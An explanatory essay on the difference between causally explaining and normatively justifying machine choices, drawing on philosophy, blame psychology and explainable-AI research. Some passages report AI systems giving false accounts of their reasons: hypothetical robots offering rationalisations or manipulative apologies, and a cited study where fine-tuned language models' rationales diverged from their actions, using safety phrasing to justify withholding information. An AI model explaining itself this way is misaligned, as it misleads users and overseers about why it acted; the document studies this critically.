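# Causal explanation and normative justification of machine choices

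## What is the difference between explaining a choice and justifying it?

When a machine does something unexpected, people may ask it why. A causal explanation describes the process or mechanism that produced the choice. A justification gives reasons to show that the choice was acceptable by some norm, and it can succeed or fail. Philosophers make a similar distinction for human action, and researchers in robotics and explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, now apply it to machines.

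In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) describe a robot with a low battery that stays where it is rather than risk hitting a child who is blocking its charging station. They point out that an observer who isn't told about the obstacle would see only a robot that failed to recharge.

Suppose the owner finds the robot's battery nearly flat and asks why it did not recharge. One answer describes the mechanism. The camera registered an object in front of the dock, the path planner found no route with enough clearance, and the wheels received no command to turn. A second answer gives the robot's reason, which is that a child was in the way and driving on might have hurt her. A third justifies the choice, because a child's safety matters more than a full battery and every route to the charger would have put her at risk. All three answers can be true at once. A neighbour who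 knew nothing about the robot's software could give the third as well as the robot could, but the first two depend on what happened inside the machine.

(Philosophers dispute whether a machine can have reasons at all. "The robot's reason" means here only a consideration that its software represented and used in selecting the action.)

### Norms and priorities

A norm is a standard that makes some actions forbidden, obligatory or permissible in a given setting. The charging robot has at least two norms, to keep enough power for its work and to avoid endangering people. With the child at the dock, it cannot satisfy both. This is a norm conflict, where every available action violates at least one norm. The machine resolves the conflict using its priorities, the ranking or weights that determine which norm it will violate.

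Arnold and colleagues give each norm a priority level and, within that level, a weight. The robot will not break a higher-level norm even once, however many breaches of a lower-level norm that would prevent, just as nobody would kill a party guest to avoid forgetting names. The robot trades off norms on the same level by weight. If two such norms have weights w₁ and w₂, it prefers k₁ breaches of the first to k₂ breaches of the second exactly when k₁w₁ < k₂w₂.

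If the child's safety sits on the higher level, the robot at the dock will not accept a collision to avoid any number of missed charges. If safety and charging share a level, with a weight of 50 for a collision and 1 for a missed charge, the robot will accept a collision to avoid 51 missed charges. On an ordinary afternoon both robots stay still, and both can truthfully mention the child. Other designs rank reasons instead of norms. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) presents GRACE, an architecture for AI agents that contains a priority relation fixing which of two competing reasons takes precedence.

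### Explanatory, motivating and normative reasons

The word "reason" causes confusion because it is used in both explanation and justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three uses by the question each one answers. A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which the agent acted. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why the agent acted, even if the agent never thought about it.

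Shakespeare's Othello shows that motivating, explanatory and normative reasons can differ. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into thinking her unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but the killing is explained by his belief that she was unfaithful. Even if infidelity could count in favour of murder, he has no normative reason to kill her, because she is faithful.

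Donald Davidson did not separate the motivating reason from the explanatory one. He argued in 1963 that an agent's reason is a pair of mental states, a desire and a belief, that cause the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is now a minority view, partly because it misdescribes deliberation. Othello, for example, thinks about what Desdemona has done, not about his own mental states. The distinction also matters in practice for a robot. If the robot's camera had mistaken a coat on a chair for a child, the robot would have acted on the false consideration that a child was there. It would be true that the camera had classified a coat as a child, and an engineer could use that fact to repair it.

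Normative reasons also vary in strength, so a reason for an action can be outweighed by a stronger reason against it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use a standard example. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you could save a drowning child. You ought to save the child, but the promise still gives you a reason to meet your friend, which helps explain why you feel you should apologise afterwards. The charging robot's reason to recharge also still counts when it is outweighed, so the robot would do well to warn its owner that it may miss the evening's work.

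### What people want when they ask "why?"

We can't tell from the owner's question which of these things they want to know. An engineer looking for a fault wants to know the mechanism. A parent who saw the robot creeping towards a child wants to know whether its conduct was acceptable, and a diagram of the path planner would do little to reassure them.

In *Deep opacity and AI*, the philosopher Müller (2025) finds that people who complain about automated decisions also want both an explanation and a justification. Someone who asks why a computer rejected their credit card application is looking for "a justification in terms of reasons" as well as for causes, because they worry that the system used the wrong criteria. If so, even a complete causal account may not fully answer their question.

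In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank that declines Lucie's mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 connections, and describes how programmers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. It even lets her watch her own data, some 100,000 integers, pass through the layers until the network outputs 550. Lucie still doesn't know why she got that score. She asks whether it was because of her low income, her late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter, and the bank cannot tell her.

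Cappelen and Dever, also philosophers, built the story to ask what the states of such a network mean, but it is just as instructive about justification. If the bank had been able to name the late payments, Lucie would have learned what lowered her score, but she could still have asked whether payments missed so long ago ought to keep her from getting a house. More detail about the network would not answer that question. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that methods for explaining AI have concentrated on descriptive answers, and that the people affected by the decisions need justifications too.

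### How each answer can fail

An explanation fails if it is false. If something other than the child caused the planner to stop the robot, then saying that it stopped because of the child is a bad explanation, even if stopping was sensible.

A justification can fail in more ways than an explanation. Suppose the robot had nudged the child aside to reach the charger. It might cite a rule that gives robots right of way in the corridor, when no such rule exists. It might cite the rule that everyone must clear the corridor during a fire alarm, which is valid but does not apply because no alarm was ringing. Or it might say that it had to be charged in time to deliver medicines in the evening. This norm is valid and applies, but the child's safety outweighs it.

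*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) works through a case in which a machine weighs its duties to a patient. Warning the patient satisfies, to degree 1, the duty to minimise harm. It also violates, to degree 1 each, the duties to do the patient good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Under the machine's ranking of duties, the warning is still justified because minimising harm overrides both violations. Someone who thinks autonomy should have taken priority disagrees with that ranking, and proof that the machine computed the result this way would not answer her objection.

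Explanations and justifications are easy to confuse because both depend on facts. If there was no child, then an appeal to the child's safety fails as a justification too, since the norm had nothing to apply to. But facts about the robot's internal processing can make its explanation false without weakening the justification for what it did.

### Four combinations

A machine's explanation can therefore be true or false whether or not its choice is acceptable, and all four combinations can occur in robots.

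In the original story, the explanation that the robot stayed still because of the child is true, and staying still was right.

A choice can be correctly explained and still be unacceptable. Arnold and colleagues describe a Starship delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped on a kerb cut, the ramp between pavement and road, and left a student in a wheelchair stuck on the street. The robot stopped there because its designers had built it to wait at that spot until the light allowed it to cross. This explanation was correct, but nobody took it as a defence. It was still useful for locating the fault, and the designers promised to change the robot's map so that it would no longer block kerb cuts.

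Now suppose that the charging robot had cancelled its trip before the camera picked up the child, because an outdated schedule entry showed the dock as occupied by another machine. Asked why it stayed put, it answers that a child was in the way. There was a child, and staying put was right, but the child was not why the robot stayed. Its answer is a rationalisation, a justification built after the choice from considerations that did not produce it. No harm has been done this time, but the owner will now expect the robot to stop for children, and the incident is no evidence that it does.

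Knoks and Slavkovik describe a human case in which a donor gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. The donation is right, but the donor has not responded to anything that made it right. Knoks and Slavkovik use "justified" to assess an agent's response to a situation, so on their usage the donor's response is unjustified even though the act was right. The same applies to the robot with the outdated schedule.

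In the remaining case, the explanation is false and the choice is unacceptable. Arnold and colleagues imagine a robot that says it is sorry if it has hurt someone and was only trying to help, although nothing in its design represents helping or uses it to guide actions. The cited norm, which the machine names in its answer, then need not be connected to the operative norm, which shaped its choice. Arnold and colleagues call such explanations "crass and manipulative".

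Evidence from language models suggests that the problem is real. *Follow the Norm* (2026) reports a test of three models on 100 moral dilemmas. The models were fine-tuned (trained further) on rules of thumb that either followed or broke social norms, and were tested under system prompts that steered them in a good or a bad direction. In all three models, the rationale diverged systematically from the action selected. Misaligned versions justified withholding information with phrases associated with safety, such as "setting boundaries". Such a mismatch is a good reason to doubt that the rationale reports what caused the choice, though it doesn't show what did.

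### The definition in AI surveys

A definition from a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton allows all four combinations. As quoted by Knoks and Slavkovik, who think it reflects how many AI researchers understand the matter, a justification "explains why a decision is a good one" and "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made". The definition uses "explain" for both ideas, which is probably partly why people confuse them, but its second clause distinguishes them clearly enough. Whether a decision is good depends on the situation and the norms that apply to it, and one can often establish both without examining how the machine works internally.

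Courts already separate justification from explanation to some extent. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes an appeal judge reviewing a trial judge's decision. The appeal judge asks whether the stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors, but does not try to discover what actually moved the trial judge, such as a former prosecutor's bias towards the police. Babic and colleagues conclude that people subject to automated decisions have most to gain from a right to a justification. They accept, however, that evidence of a bribe to the trial judge would be relevant, so even in their model, how a decision came about can matter when there is reason to suspect it.

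Other writers treat explanation as part of justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), drawing on legal scholarship, defines an explanation as an account of the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification as that account plus a demonstration that the decision was right and just. On this view, a justification fails if its explanation is false. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), which concerns machines that refuse instructions, requires more: a justification must show both why the decision was made and why another would not have been possible. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should preserve, instead follows earlier work by Henin and Le Métayer, who hold that explanations and justifications differ in kind.

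The disagreement is partly about what the word "justification" means, but the looser definition has an advantage. Under it, we can say that there was a good justification for the robot with the outdated schedule to stay put, even though the robot's account of itself was false. Under the legal definition, we would have to say that the robot had offered no justification at all. The drawback of the looser definition is that an owner who has heard a sound justification may still have learned nothing about how the robot makes its choices.

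## How do people explain actions, and where does justification come in?

When people question a robot, they use habits they formed by explaining one another's actions. Many researchers who study robots' explanations describe those habits with a theory by Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University. The theory covers both causes and reasons. Justification comes in when people use the reasons to decide how much blame someone deserves.

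In *Attributions as Behavior Explanations*, Malle (2003) meant the theory to replace attribution theory, which in its textbook form treats people as looking for whichever factor a behaviour varies with. Psychologists in that tradition also sorted explanations by whether they pointed to the person or to the situation. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, question this sorting with the example of a man who ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room. The explanation mentions both the man's thought and a bear in his situation, but the important point is that it gives his reason for running.

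### Was it intentional?

Suppose an elderly man has told his home-care robot not to discuss his health with his family. He then stops taking his heart tablets and ignores the robot's reminders. On the third day, the robot messages his daughter about it. The robot had to break either a norm of confidentiality or a norm of protecting him from harm, and it broke confidentiality. The man asks the robot why it told her.

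On Malle's theory, people first decide whether the behaviour was intentional. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) lists five components of the ordinary concept of intentional action: desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. If the robot told the daughter intentionally, it wanted some outcome, believed the message would help bring it about, intended to send it, had the skill to do so and was aware of doing it. In typical cases, people recognise an intentional act within a few hundred milliseconds, without working through this list.

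If they decide that the behaviour was unintentional, they give a cause explanation. A pedestrian fell because there was ice on the pavement. The ice brought about the fall, but it was not the pedestrian's reason for falling. (Malle's "cause explanation" is narrower than "causal explanation", which covers the process behind any choice, intentional or not.)

### Three ways to explain an intentional action

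An intentional action can have a reason explanation, a causal history of reasons explanation or an enabling factor explanation.

Reason explanations, the most common kind, cite the beliefs, desires and valuings in light of which the agent decided to act. A valuing is an attitude for or against something, such as liking it or thinking it important. Someone might take the train because she thinks it is faster (a belief), wants to arrive by noon (a desire) or likes the view (a valuing).

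Every reason explanation rests on two assumptions. The first, subjectivity, is that the explanation presents the situation as the agent saw it. The traveller's belief that the train is faster can be her reason even if the bus would have been faster. The second, rationality, is that the reasons make the action sensible from the agent's point of view. Her belief that the train is blue would not normally explain her choice, because it gives her no reason to board. Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes research in which people judged that behaviour and explanations made no sense when the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions were inconsistent.

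A causal history of reasons explanation cites the background factors that led the agent to have its reasons. Knobe and Malle give two explanations of why a woman called Jessie punished her son. One is that she thought he had broken the window, and the other is that she is a tyrant. Jessie could have reasoned from the broken window to the punishment. Her tyrannical character may also have led her to punish him, but she would hardly have thought "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son".

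An enabling factor explanation takes the intention for granted and describes how the agent managed to carry it out. For example, a climber reached the summit because she had trained for a year and the weather held. Neither fact explains why she wanted to climb the mountain.

The father could hear an answer in any of these modes:

| Mode | Answer to the father | How the robot looks |
|---|---|---|
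| Cause | A software update reset its privacy settings, and the message went out by accident. | Faulty, and not in control |
| Reason (belief) | It thought another missed dose could give you a stroke. | Responsive to the situation as it understood it |
| Reason (desire) | It wanted someone to take you to a doctor. | Purposeful |
| Reason (valuing) | It considers your safety more important than your privacy. | Principled, or perhaps high-handed |
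| Causal history of reasons | Its manufacturer trained it on records from hospitals where nurses report every missed dose. | A product of its training |
| Enabling factor | It had your daughter's number and a working connection. | Capable, with its purpose unexplained |

The accident answer is incompatible with the other five in the table, but those five can all be true of the same message. A manufacturer that writes the robot's replies can therefore make the robot look either principled or like a mere product of its training without saying anything false.

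Knobe and Malle use a human example to show how the mode of explanation affects an agent's apparent freedom. A woman explaining why she cleaned her desk could say that her parents always made her keep things organised, that she is compulsively neat, or that she thought a clean desk would help her study. She looks least free in the first answer, and free and in control in the last, because there she emphasises her own goals and beliefs. Knobe and Malle are arguing from an example rather than reporting an experimental result, but the same contrast is easy to see between the hospital records and the robot's belief about a stroke.

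In a norm conflict, only the valuing gives any information about the robot's priorities. A second robot might share the first one's belief about the stroke and its desire to get the father to a doctor, yet keep his secret because it ranked confidentiality higher. The father could not tell from the belief and the desire which of the two robots he owned. Even the valuing would not show him how much danger the robot would tolerate before it broke a confidence.

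The mode of explanation also depends on who is explaining. Knobe and Malle argue that people use more reason explanations for their own actions than for other people's, because they usually know, or believe they know, why they acted. Observers often don't know the agent's reasons and have to explain the action another way. The father is an observer, so if the robot offers no reason, he may well explain its action by a trait, such as nosiness.

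### Reasons without justification

A thief takes a bicycle because he wants money and thinks he can sell it. This reason explanation shows why the theft made sense from his point of view, but it doesn't make the theft acceptable. Rationality in Malle's theory is a fit between the action and the agent's own beliefs, desires and valuings, whereas a justification has to appeal to a norm that applies to the agent whatever he wants. The thief therefore had a motivating reason, but not necessarily a sufficient normative one.

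Learning someone's reason for an action can increase blame. Malle and colleagues give the example of a person who steals money to buy drugs, a goal that increases blame because it predicts further violations. Selfish and vengeful goals also tend to increase blame. A reason can therefore explain an action without justifying it.

Child development suggests that explaining actions and justifying them are at least partly separate abilities. According to Malle and colleagues, children explain intentional actions by reasons from the age of three, but they learn how reasons justify an action only gradually, between about five and nine. But four-year-olds can already tell that the same action may be good or bad depending on why someone did it.

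Adults easily hear a reason as a justification, partly because of how the reason is worded. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, note that people can state a reason with or without a mental state marker, a phrase such as "it thought" or "it wanted". A speaker who says "it told her because it thought you were in danger" can add that the robot was wrong. Without the marker, in "it told her because you were in danger", the speaker asserts that the danger was real, and a real danger counts in favour of telling the daughter. Once the listener adds the norm that one should protect people from harm, the explanation becomes a justification.

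Wording can also reflect the speaker's attitude. Knobe and Malle argue that people tend to think their own beliefs true and their own actions justified, that observers often don't share this bias, and that the difference affects how each phrases an explanation. A robot that leaves "I thought" out of its answers will therefore sound more as if it is defending its conduct than reporting it, whether or not its designers intended this.

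People also explain themselves partly to look good. Thellman and de Graaf distinguish between fitting an explanation to what the listener knows and impression management, in which the explainer tries to influence how the listener evaluates them. The same sentence can do both, so the listener can't tell its purpose from the sentence alone.

### How people weigh reasons when they blame

People also need reasons to decide how much to blame someone. Malle and colleagues separate blame from the judgment that an event was bad or an action wrong. The father might say "it was just wrong to tell her" without giving a reason. But if he says that the robot deserves blame, others will expect him to justify this by pointing to what the robot knew, intended or could have avoided. Malle and colleagues call this requirement warrant. In *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, Malle, Guglielmo, Voiklis and colleagues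 (2022) add that communities set standards of evidence for blame because unfounded criticism harms everyone involved, including the critic.

According to the Path Model of Blame, people judge blame by working through a series of questions. They first ask whether an event violated a norm, then, if it did, whether an agent caused it, and if so, whether the agent did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons and blame the agent less the better those reasons justify the act. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and whether it could have done so.

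On this model, each mode of explanation gives the father something different to judge. If he believes that the robot sent the message by accident, he has no reasons to assess and will want to know whether it should and could have prevented the accident. If he hears that the robot thought he might have a stroke, he can assess that reason, and Malle and colleagues list serving a greater good among the typical reasons that reduce blame. An explanation that cites the hospital records implies that the robot acted intentionally and shows where its reasons came from, but he still has to guess what those reasons were.

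This explains much of the shift from reasons to justification. Malle and colleagues stress that once an act looks intentional and bad, people consider whether the agent's reasons justify it, even if the agent never presents them as an excuse. The robot may give its reason only to inform the father, but he will still weigh it as a defence.

The Path Model also concerns reasons as the person judging understands them. If the father believes a false account of why the robot sent the message, his blame should, on this model, fall as much as if the account were true. Judging justifications well would not protect him from this mistake.

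Malle and colleagues report experiments from their own laboratory that support the order of the questions. In one set, participants read about norm violations and could ask anything before deciding who or what was to blame. When they knew only that something bad had happened, they mostly asked what caused it. When they knew an agent had caused it, they mostly asked whether it was intentional, and when they knew it was intentional, they mostly asked about the agent's reasons. In another set, the experimenters offered particular kinds of information, and participants most often and most quickly accepted the kind the model predicted, even with only two seconds to respond.

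A further experiment tested the division into two paths. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident, and judged how much he was to blame. Some then learned whether Eric could have prevented the injury, which fits an accident. Others learned his reason for breaking her arm, which means that he did it on purpose. Participants took longer to revise their judgment in the second case, as one would expect if they had to go back and take the other path. They were still slower when the experimenters made such switches far more common than the alternative, so surprise probably doesn't account for the delay.

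The order may be less tidy outside the laboratory. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman's reply to the theory, argues that blame may be part of a repeating process that runs in both directions and is affected by people's thoughts about what might have happened otherwise. If she is right, a father's existing anger may change how he sees the robot's part in what happened. The Path Model itself allows shortcuts, since a single fact can settle several questions at once, and it allows emotion and motivation to influence the judgment. The experiments are good evidence that people look for reasons after they have identified an intentional violation, but weaker evidence that they weigh those reasons impartially.

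Even when people agree about the reason for an act, they may disagree about whether it justifies the act. Malle and colleagues say the judgment depends on the community's norms, the ideology of the person judging and the status of the person who broke the norm. The daughter may therefore excuse the robot while her father blames it.

Even a good justification may not remove every objection. Malle and colleagues leave open whether people still call an act wrong when they think the agent had a justified reason for it. They suggest that killing in self-defence might leave "a twinge of negative evaluation". The father could decide that the robot doesn't deserve blame and still feel that it betrayed him.

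### Should robots explain themselves in these terms?

In *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (2017), Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued that robots should explain their actions using the concepts people use to explain human behaviour. As Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* summarises the argument, people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, so they will expect those agents to explain themselves in the same terms.

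Thellman and de Graaf restate the proposal in more detail. They argue that a robot should explain its intentional actions by its reasons, in terms of beliefs and desires, and its accidents by their causes, so it should be able to tell the two apart. They accept that engineers need other kinds of account, such as a decision tree. The father wants the few considerations that mattered, not a list of every goal the robot tracked and every action it rejected. He probably also wants to know why the robot told his daughter instead of, say, calling his doctor.

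The proposal also requires accuracy. Thellman and de Graaf point out that understanding an action requires identifying the specific desire that gave rise to it, not just one that the action could have satisfied. Telling the daughter could have served a desire to protect the father, to please the daughter or to reduce the manufacturer's legal risk. All three would make the message look sensible, so we can't determine from the rationality assumption which desire led to it, and someone has to check the robot.

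*People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019) reports a follow-up experiment that tested whether people explain robots as they explain humans. Thellman and de Graaf cite its results, along with another study's, as evidence that people spontaneously apply the same explanatory tools to both. This supports the 2017 prediction about what people will expect, but it doesn't show that a robot has anything inside it that matches the words people use to explain it.

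Research on self-driving cars suggests the same, although a car looks nothing like a person. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) reports two surveys. In the first, 54 people explained what autonomous vehicles did in 14 scenarios, and in the second, 356 people rated such explanations for complexity, quality and trustworthiness. As the title indicates, people explained the vehicles' behaviour partly by its purpose.

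However, people expect only some kinds of mental terms from a robot. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the human-like explanations referred to what the robot perceived, wanted or thought. Very few mentioned its feelings or choices, and only two explicitly named an alternative the robot could have taken. In a norm conflict, though, the father needs to hear about the alternative and why the robot rejected it. If designers copy only the explanations people expect, they may leave out the comparison that a justification depends on.

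### Do people believe in the minds they describe?

People may use mental terms for robots without believing that robots have minds. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, bases this objection on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict and explain a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, whether or not we think it really has them. Two people could both say that the robot wanted to protect the father, one meaning it literally and the other as shorthand for what the software does. Datteri notes that few experiments on human–robot interaction have set out to study directly which meaning people intend.

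The objection does little to weaken the practical part of de Graaf and Malle's proposal. If people find it convenient to understand a robot in terms of beliefs and desires, the robot can explain itself in those terms, whatever they think about its mind. The objection does more to weaken any inference from how people talk about robots to what they believe about them, because people can say a robot "wanted" or "thought" something whether or not they believe it has a mind.

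The difference could also matter for blame. Malle and colleagues hold that people blame an agent only if they think it can understand and remember norms and intentionally change its behaviour in response, which is why nobody blames an infant. If "it wanted to protect you" is only shorthand, the father might accept it as an explanation and blame only the manufacturer. If he means it literally, he might blame or excuse the robot.

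Some evidence suggests that mental attributions to robots are more than a way of talking. Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under one cup to another while it looked away. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's behaviour by saying that it believed the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf doubt that current robots can form such second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about someone else's mental state. The participants who attributed this belief to Pepper were also less willing to accept seemingly unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation over resources. The attribution was thus related to how they dealt with the robot, but the experimenters did not assign people to make it, so some other difference between the participants could explain both.

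## Can a machine have reasons of its own?

When someone says that a robot sent a message because it believed a man was in danger, the explanation may be literally true or only a useful way of speaking. Which it is depends on what makes a reason explanation true of anyone. Some philosophers think that a reason must cause the action it explains. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that we explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible from the agent's point of view.

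### Causes and patterns

Davidson defended the causal view by pointing out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose someone who poisons Charles wants to spare him pain but also wants him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the poisoning, and she may be wrong about which one made her do it. Davidson thought that causation was the only promising account of what "because" means when we say she did it because of one motive and not the other. He did not think this required strict laws connecting beliefs with actions, since the laws behind the causal link might be neurological, chemical or physical. As far as this argument goes, a machine's reasons could be causes that engineers would describe in terms of circuits or numerical weights.

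*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. We can use its physical make-up, its design, or the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Dennett calls the third method the intentional stance. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight by assuming it knows that it would then lose its rook. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in volume this way really does have beliefs. A lectern does not qualify, because we already know that it will stay put, and saying that it wants to do so predicts nothing new. Dennett adds that people are free to take the stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact.

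These accounts can disagree about the same machine. Suppose the father's care robot messaged his daughter to reduce its manufacturer's legal risk. If legal risk and danger to the patient always occur together, we can predict the robot's behaviour perfectly by assuming it wants to protect patients. On Davidson's account, that desire is still not its reason. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may work about equally well, and that the presence of one pattern doesn't rule out the other. The difference matters in practice to the owner, because one day danger and legal risk will probably no longer occur together, and the robot will then act on the legal risk.

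### When is a belief-and-desire explanation enough?

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, uses Dennett's intentional stance to defend a large body of work in explainable AI. Many of its methods build a simplified model of a complicated one, and critics object that the simplified model is incomplete and unfaithful to the original computation. Zerilli replies that such a model is often enough for assessing whether a decision is justified, provided that it has roughly the structure of a belief-and-desire explanation and lets people predict the system's behaviour significantly better than chance, including on new inputs.

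Zerilli argues partly from parity between humans and machines. A council that bans tall buildings could scan its members' brains to show how they reached the decision, but it is much more useful for the council to say that it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban will do so. We accept such explanations from officials, although their brains are as opaque as neural networks. Zerilli concludes that we should also accept them from machines doing the same jobs, unless some other consideration outweighs the comparison.

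He also argues that the two conditions are valuable in themselves. The belief-and-desire structure keeps the explanation short enough to understand, and successful prediction is evidence that the explanation cites the factors that mattered.

His main example is a neural network that takes 80 facts about a prisoner and estimates the risk of reoffending. The facts function as beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalisations the network has learned function as background beliefs. Suppose it rates prisoners as high risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, if they have too many previous episodes, or if they have behaved badly. Anyone who knows this can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence scores 7 will get a low risk score. If the network had instead learned to associate high risk with Hispanic heritage and a sibling's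 conviction for union picketing, the prisoner could challenge the score without knowing anything about the network's neurons.

Zerilli's other example comes from LIME, a method that approximates a complex model near a single input with a simpler one. The researchers who developed it showed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In belief-and-desire terms, the classifier believed that snow indicates a wolf, and this picture contained snow. Snow is not a property of wolves, so anyone given this explanation can reject the classification as unjustified. Zerilli claims that an explanation gives someone who knows the norms of the field what they need to judge a decision, not that it makes the decision right.

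The weak point is inferring which factors mattered from an explanation's success at predicting the model's outputs. Zerilli considers a risk model that doesn't use race but does use age and criminal history, which both correlate with it. An explanation that cites race might predict the scores well. He grants that it would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it valuable because it exposes a real correlation. It would also lead the prisoner to challenge the wrong fault, because the model has no race input to remove.

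Testers can often avoid this mistake by changing one input while holding the others constant, as several of the methods Zerilli describes already do. If a score stays the same when only the recorded race changes, the model did not use race as an input. But this test requires unusual cases, in which factors that normally occur together do not, so a long record of correct predictions about ordinary prisoners would not be enough.

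Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, criticises the parity argument. People who give reasons tend to regulate their later conduct to fit them, and the systems that generate explanations for AI do not. A council that has publicly cited its recreational facilities as a reason for a decision will find it awkward to approve a tower beside the park next year. Its explanation becomes a better guide to its behaviour partly because the council gave it publicly. When a tool explains a parole score, the network that produced the score does not change. This is a good objection to treating the two cases as equal, but it does not refute Zerilli's argument from prediction, because testers can run a network on thousands of altered cases and cannot do the same with a councillor.

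Zerilli accepts that some decisions need deeper explanations. One medical system predicted that patients with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat such patients more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the system "believed" asthma to be a good sign could not tell whether its recommendation was sound, and sending asthmatic patients home because of it could be disastrous.

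### Herbert and April

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) base their case for reason explanations on the needs of the person who makes the final decision. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, is using a hiring system to help him choose candidates for a senior post. He puts April, a Black woman, in his top three because of her relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale, knowledge of a foreign language and work abroad. The system ranks her in the top ten but not in the top three, and does not explain why.

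Herbert knows that a trustworthy organisation has accredited the system, but also that such systems can have hidden biases. The system may have marked April down for her race and gender. Or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, which would make her strengths a reason not to hire her. Herbert cannot tell which, so either keeping or dropping her would be arbitrary.

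Baum and colleagues conclude that Herbert would not be directly morally responsible for the decision. To be responsible for an action, a person must be in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but isn't in a position to know whether he is discriminating against her. Without explanations, they argue, keeping a human in charge achieves little, because the system's advice changes nothing when Herbert agrees with it, and he can't use it responsibly when he disagrees.

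Following whichever of them has the better record will sometimes work for Herbert, as Baum and colleagues accept, but the records may be equally good. Records are also hard to establish in hiring, because companies rarely find out whether they chose the best applicant.

Herbert needs an explanation that shows him where he and the system differ. They may disagree about the facts, for example because he wrongly thinks April has more experience than the others. Or they may agree about the facts but disagree about what those facts are reasons for. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system stops counting April's degree as a reason to hire her and treats the bribe as a reason not to, since it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, who in the example has low moral character, agrees about the degree but thinks that a rich, well-connected family would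 be an asset to the company.

Telling him that the system would have recommended April without the bribe would not be enough, because he still could not tell whether the bribe had counted against her or had only cancelled her degree as a reason to recommend her. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to include the system's reasons, their strengths, and whatever cancels or weakens them. When norms conflict, such an explanation would reveal much of the machine's priorities.

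They can ask a machine for reasons because they define a motivating reason functionally, as information that plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of it. They admit that a network may have no decision process of the relevant kind, that the process may be hidden among thousands of artificial neurons, or that humans may be unable to understand it. They propose building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations as the original in similar cases, and reading the reasons from that.

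But they also require a reason explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation, and the simpler system cannot guarantee this. It might reject April because she is likely to leave, while the original rejects her because of her postcode. The case of Herbert is a strong argument that he needs to know what led to the system's recommendation, but it does not show that the system has reasons to give him.

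### The case against reason explanations

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues. Graff divides theories of reason explanation into causal or dispositional theories and interpretative theories, and argues that neither kind applies to black-box models and the methods used to explain them.

Causal and dispositional theories have difficulty attributing reasons to machines because motivating reasons involve a normative attitude. An agent who acts for a reason takes something to count in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. A smoke alarm has a state that responds to smoke and makes it ring, but few people would say that the alarm takes smoke to count in favour of ringing.

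Baum and colleagues would answer that a functional role is enough for something to be a machine's reason. But if that role is only to affect the output, smoke alarms have reasons too, and the term no longer distinguishes anything. They could also require the system to weigh a consideration against others and to disregard it when something cancels it, as the hiring system does with April's degree. That would exclude the smoke alarm, though Graff could still ask why weighing something amounts to treating it as a reason.

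Researchers can at least look for such a structure inside a network. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a method for computing how strongly a neuron, or group of neurons, supports a proposition. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, a neuron might support the proposition that the image shows a 3 with strength 2.36. The method also works on language models, where the proposition a group of five neurons supports most strongly might be that a prompt is positive in tone. This makes it more plausible that something inside a network functions as a reason. But the method doesn't fully answer Graff, because a neuron can be good evidence that an image shows a 3 without the network taking anything to be good evidence.

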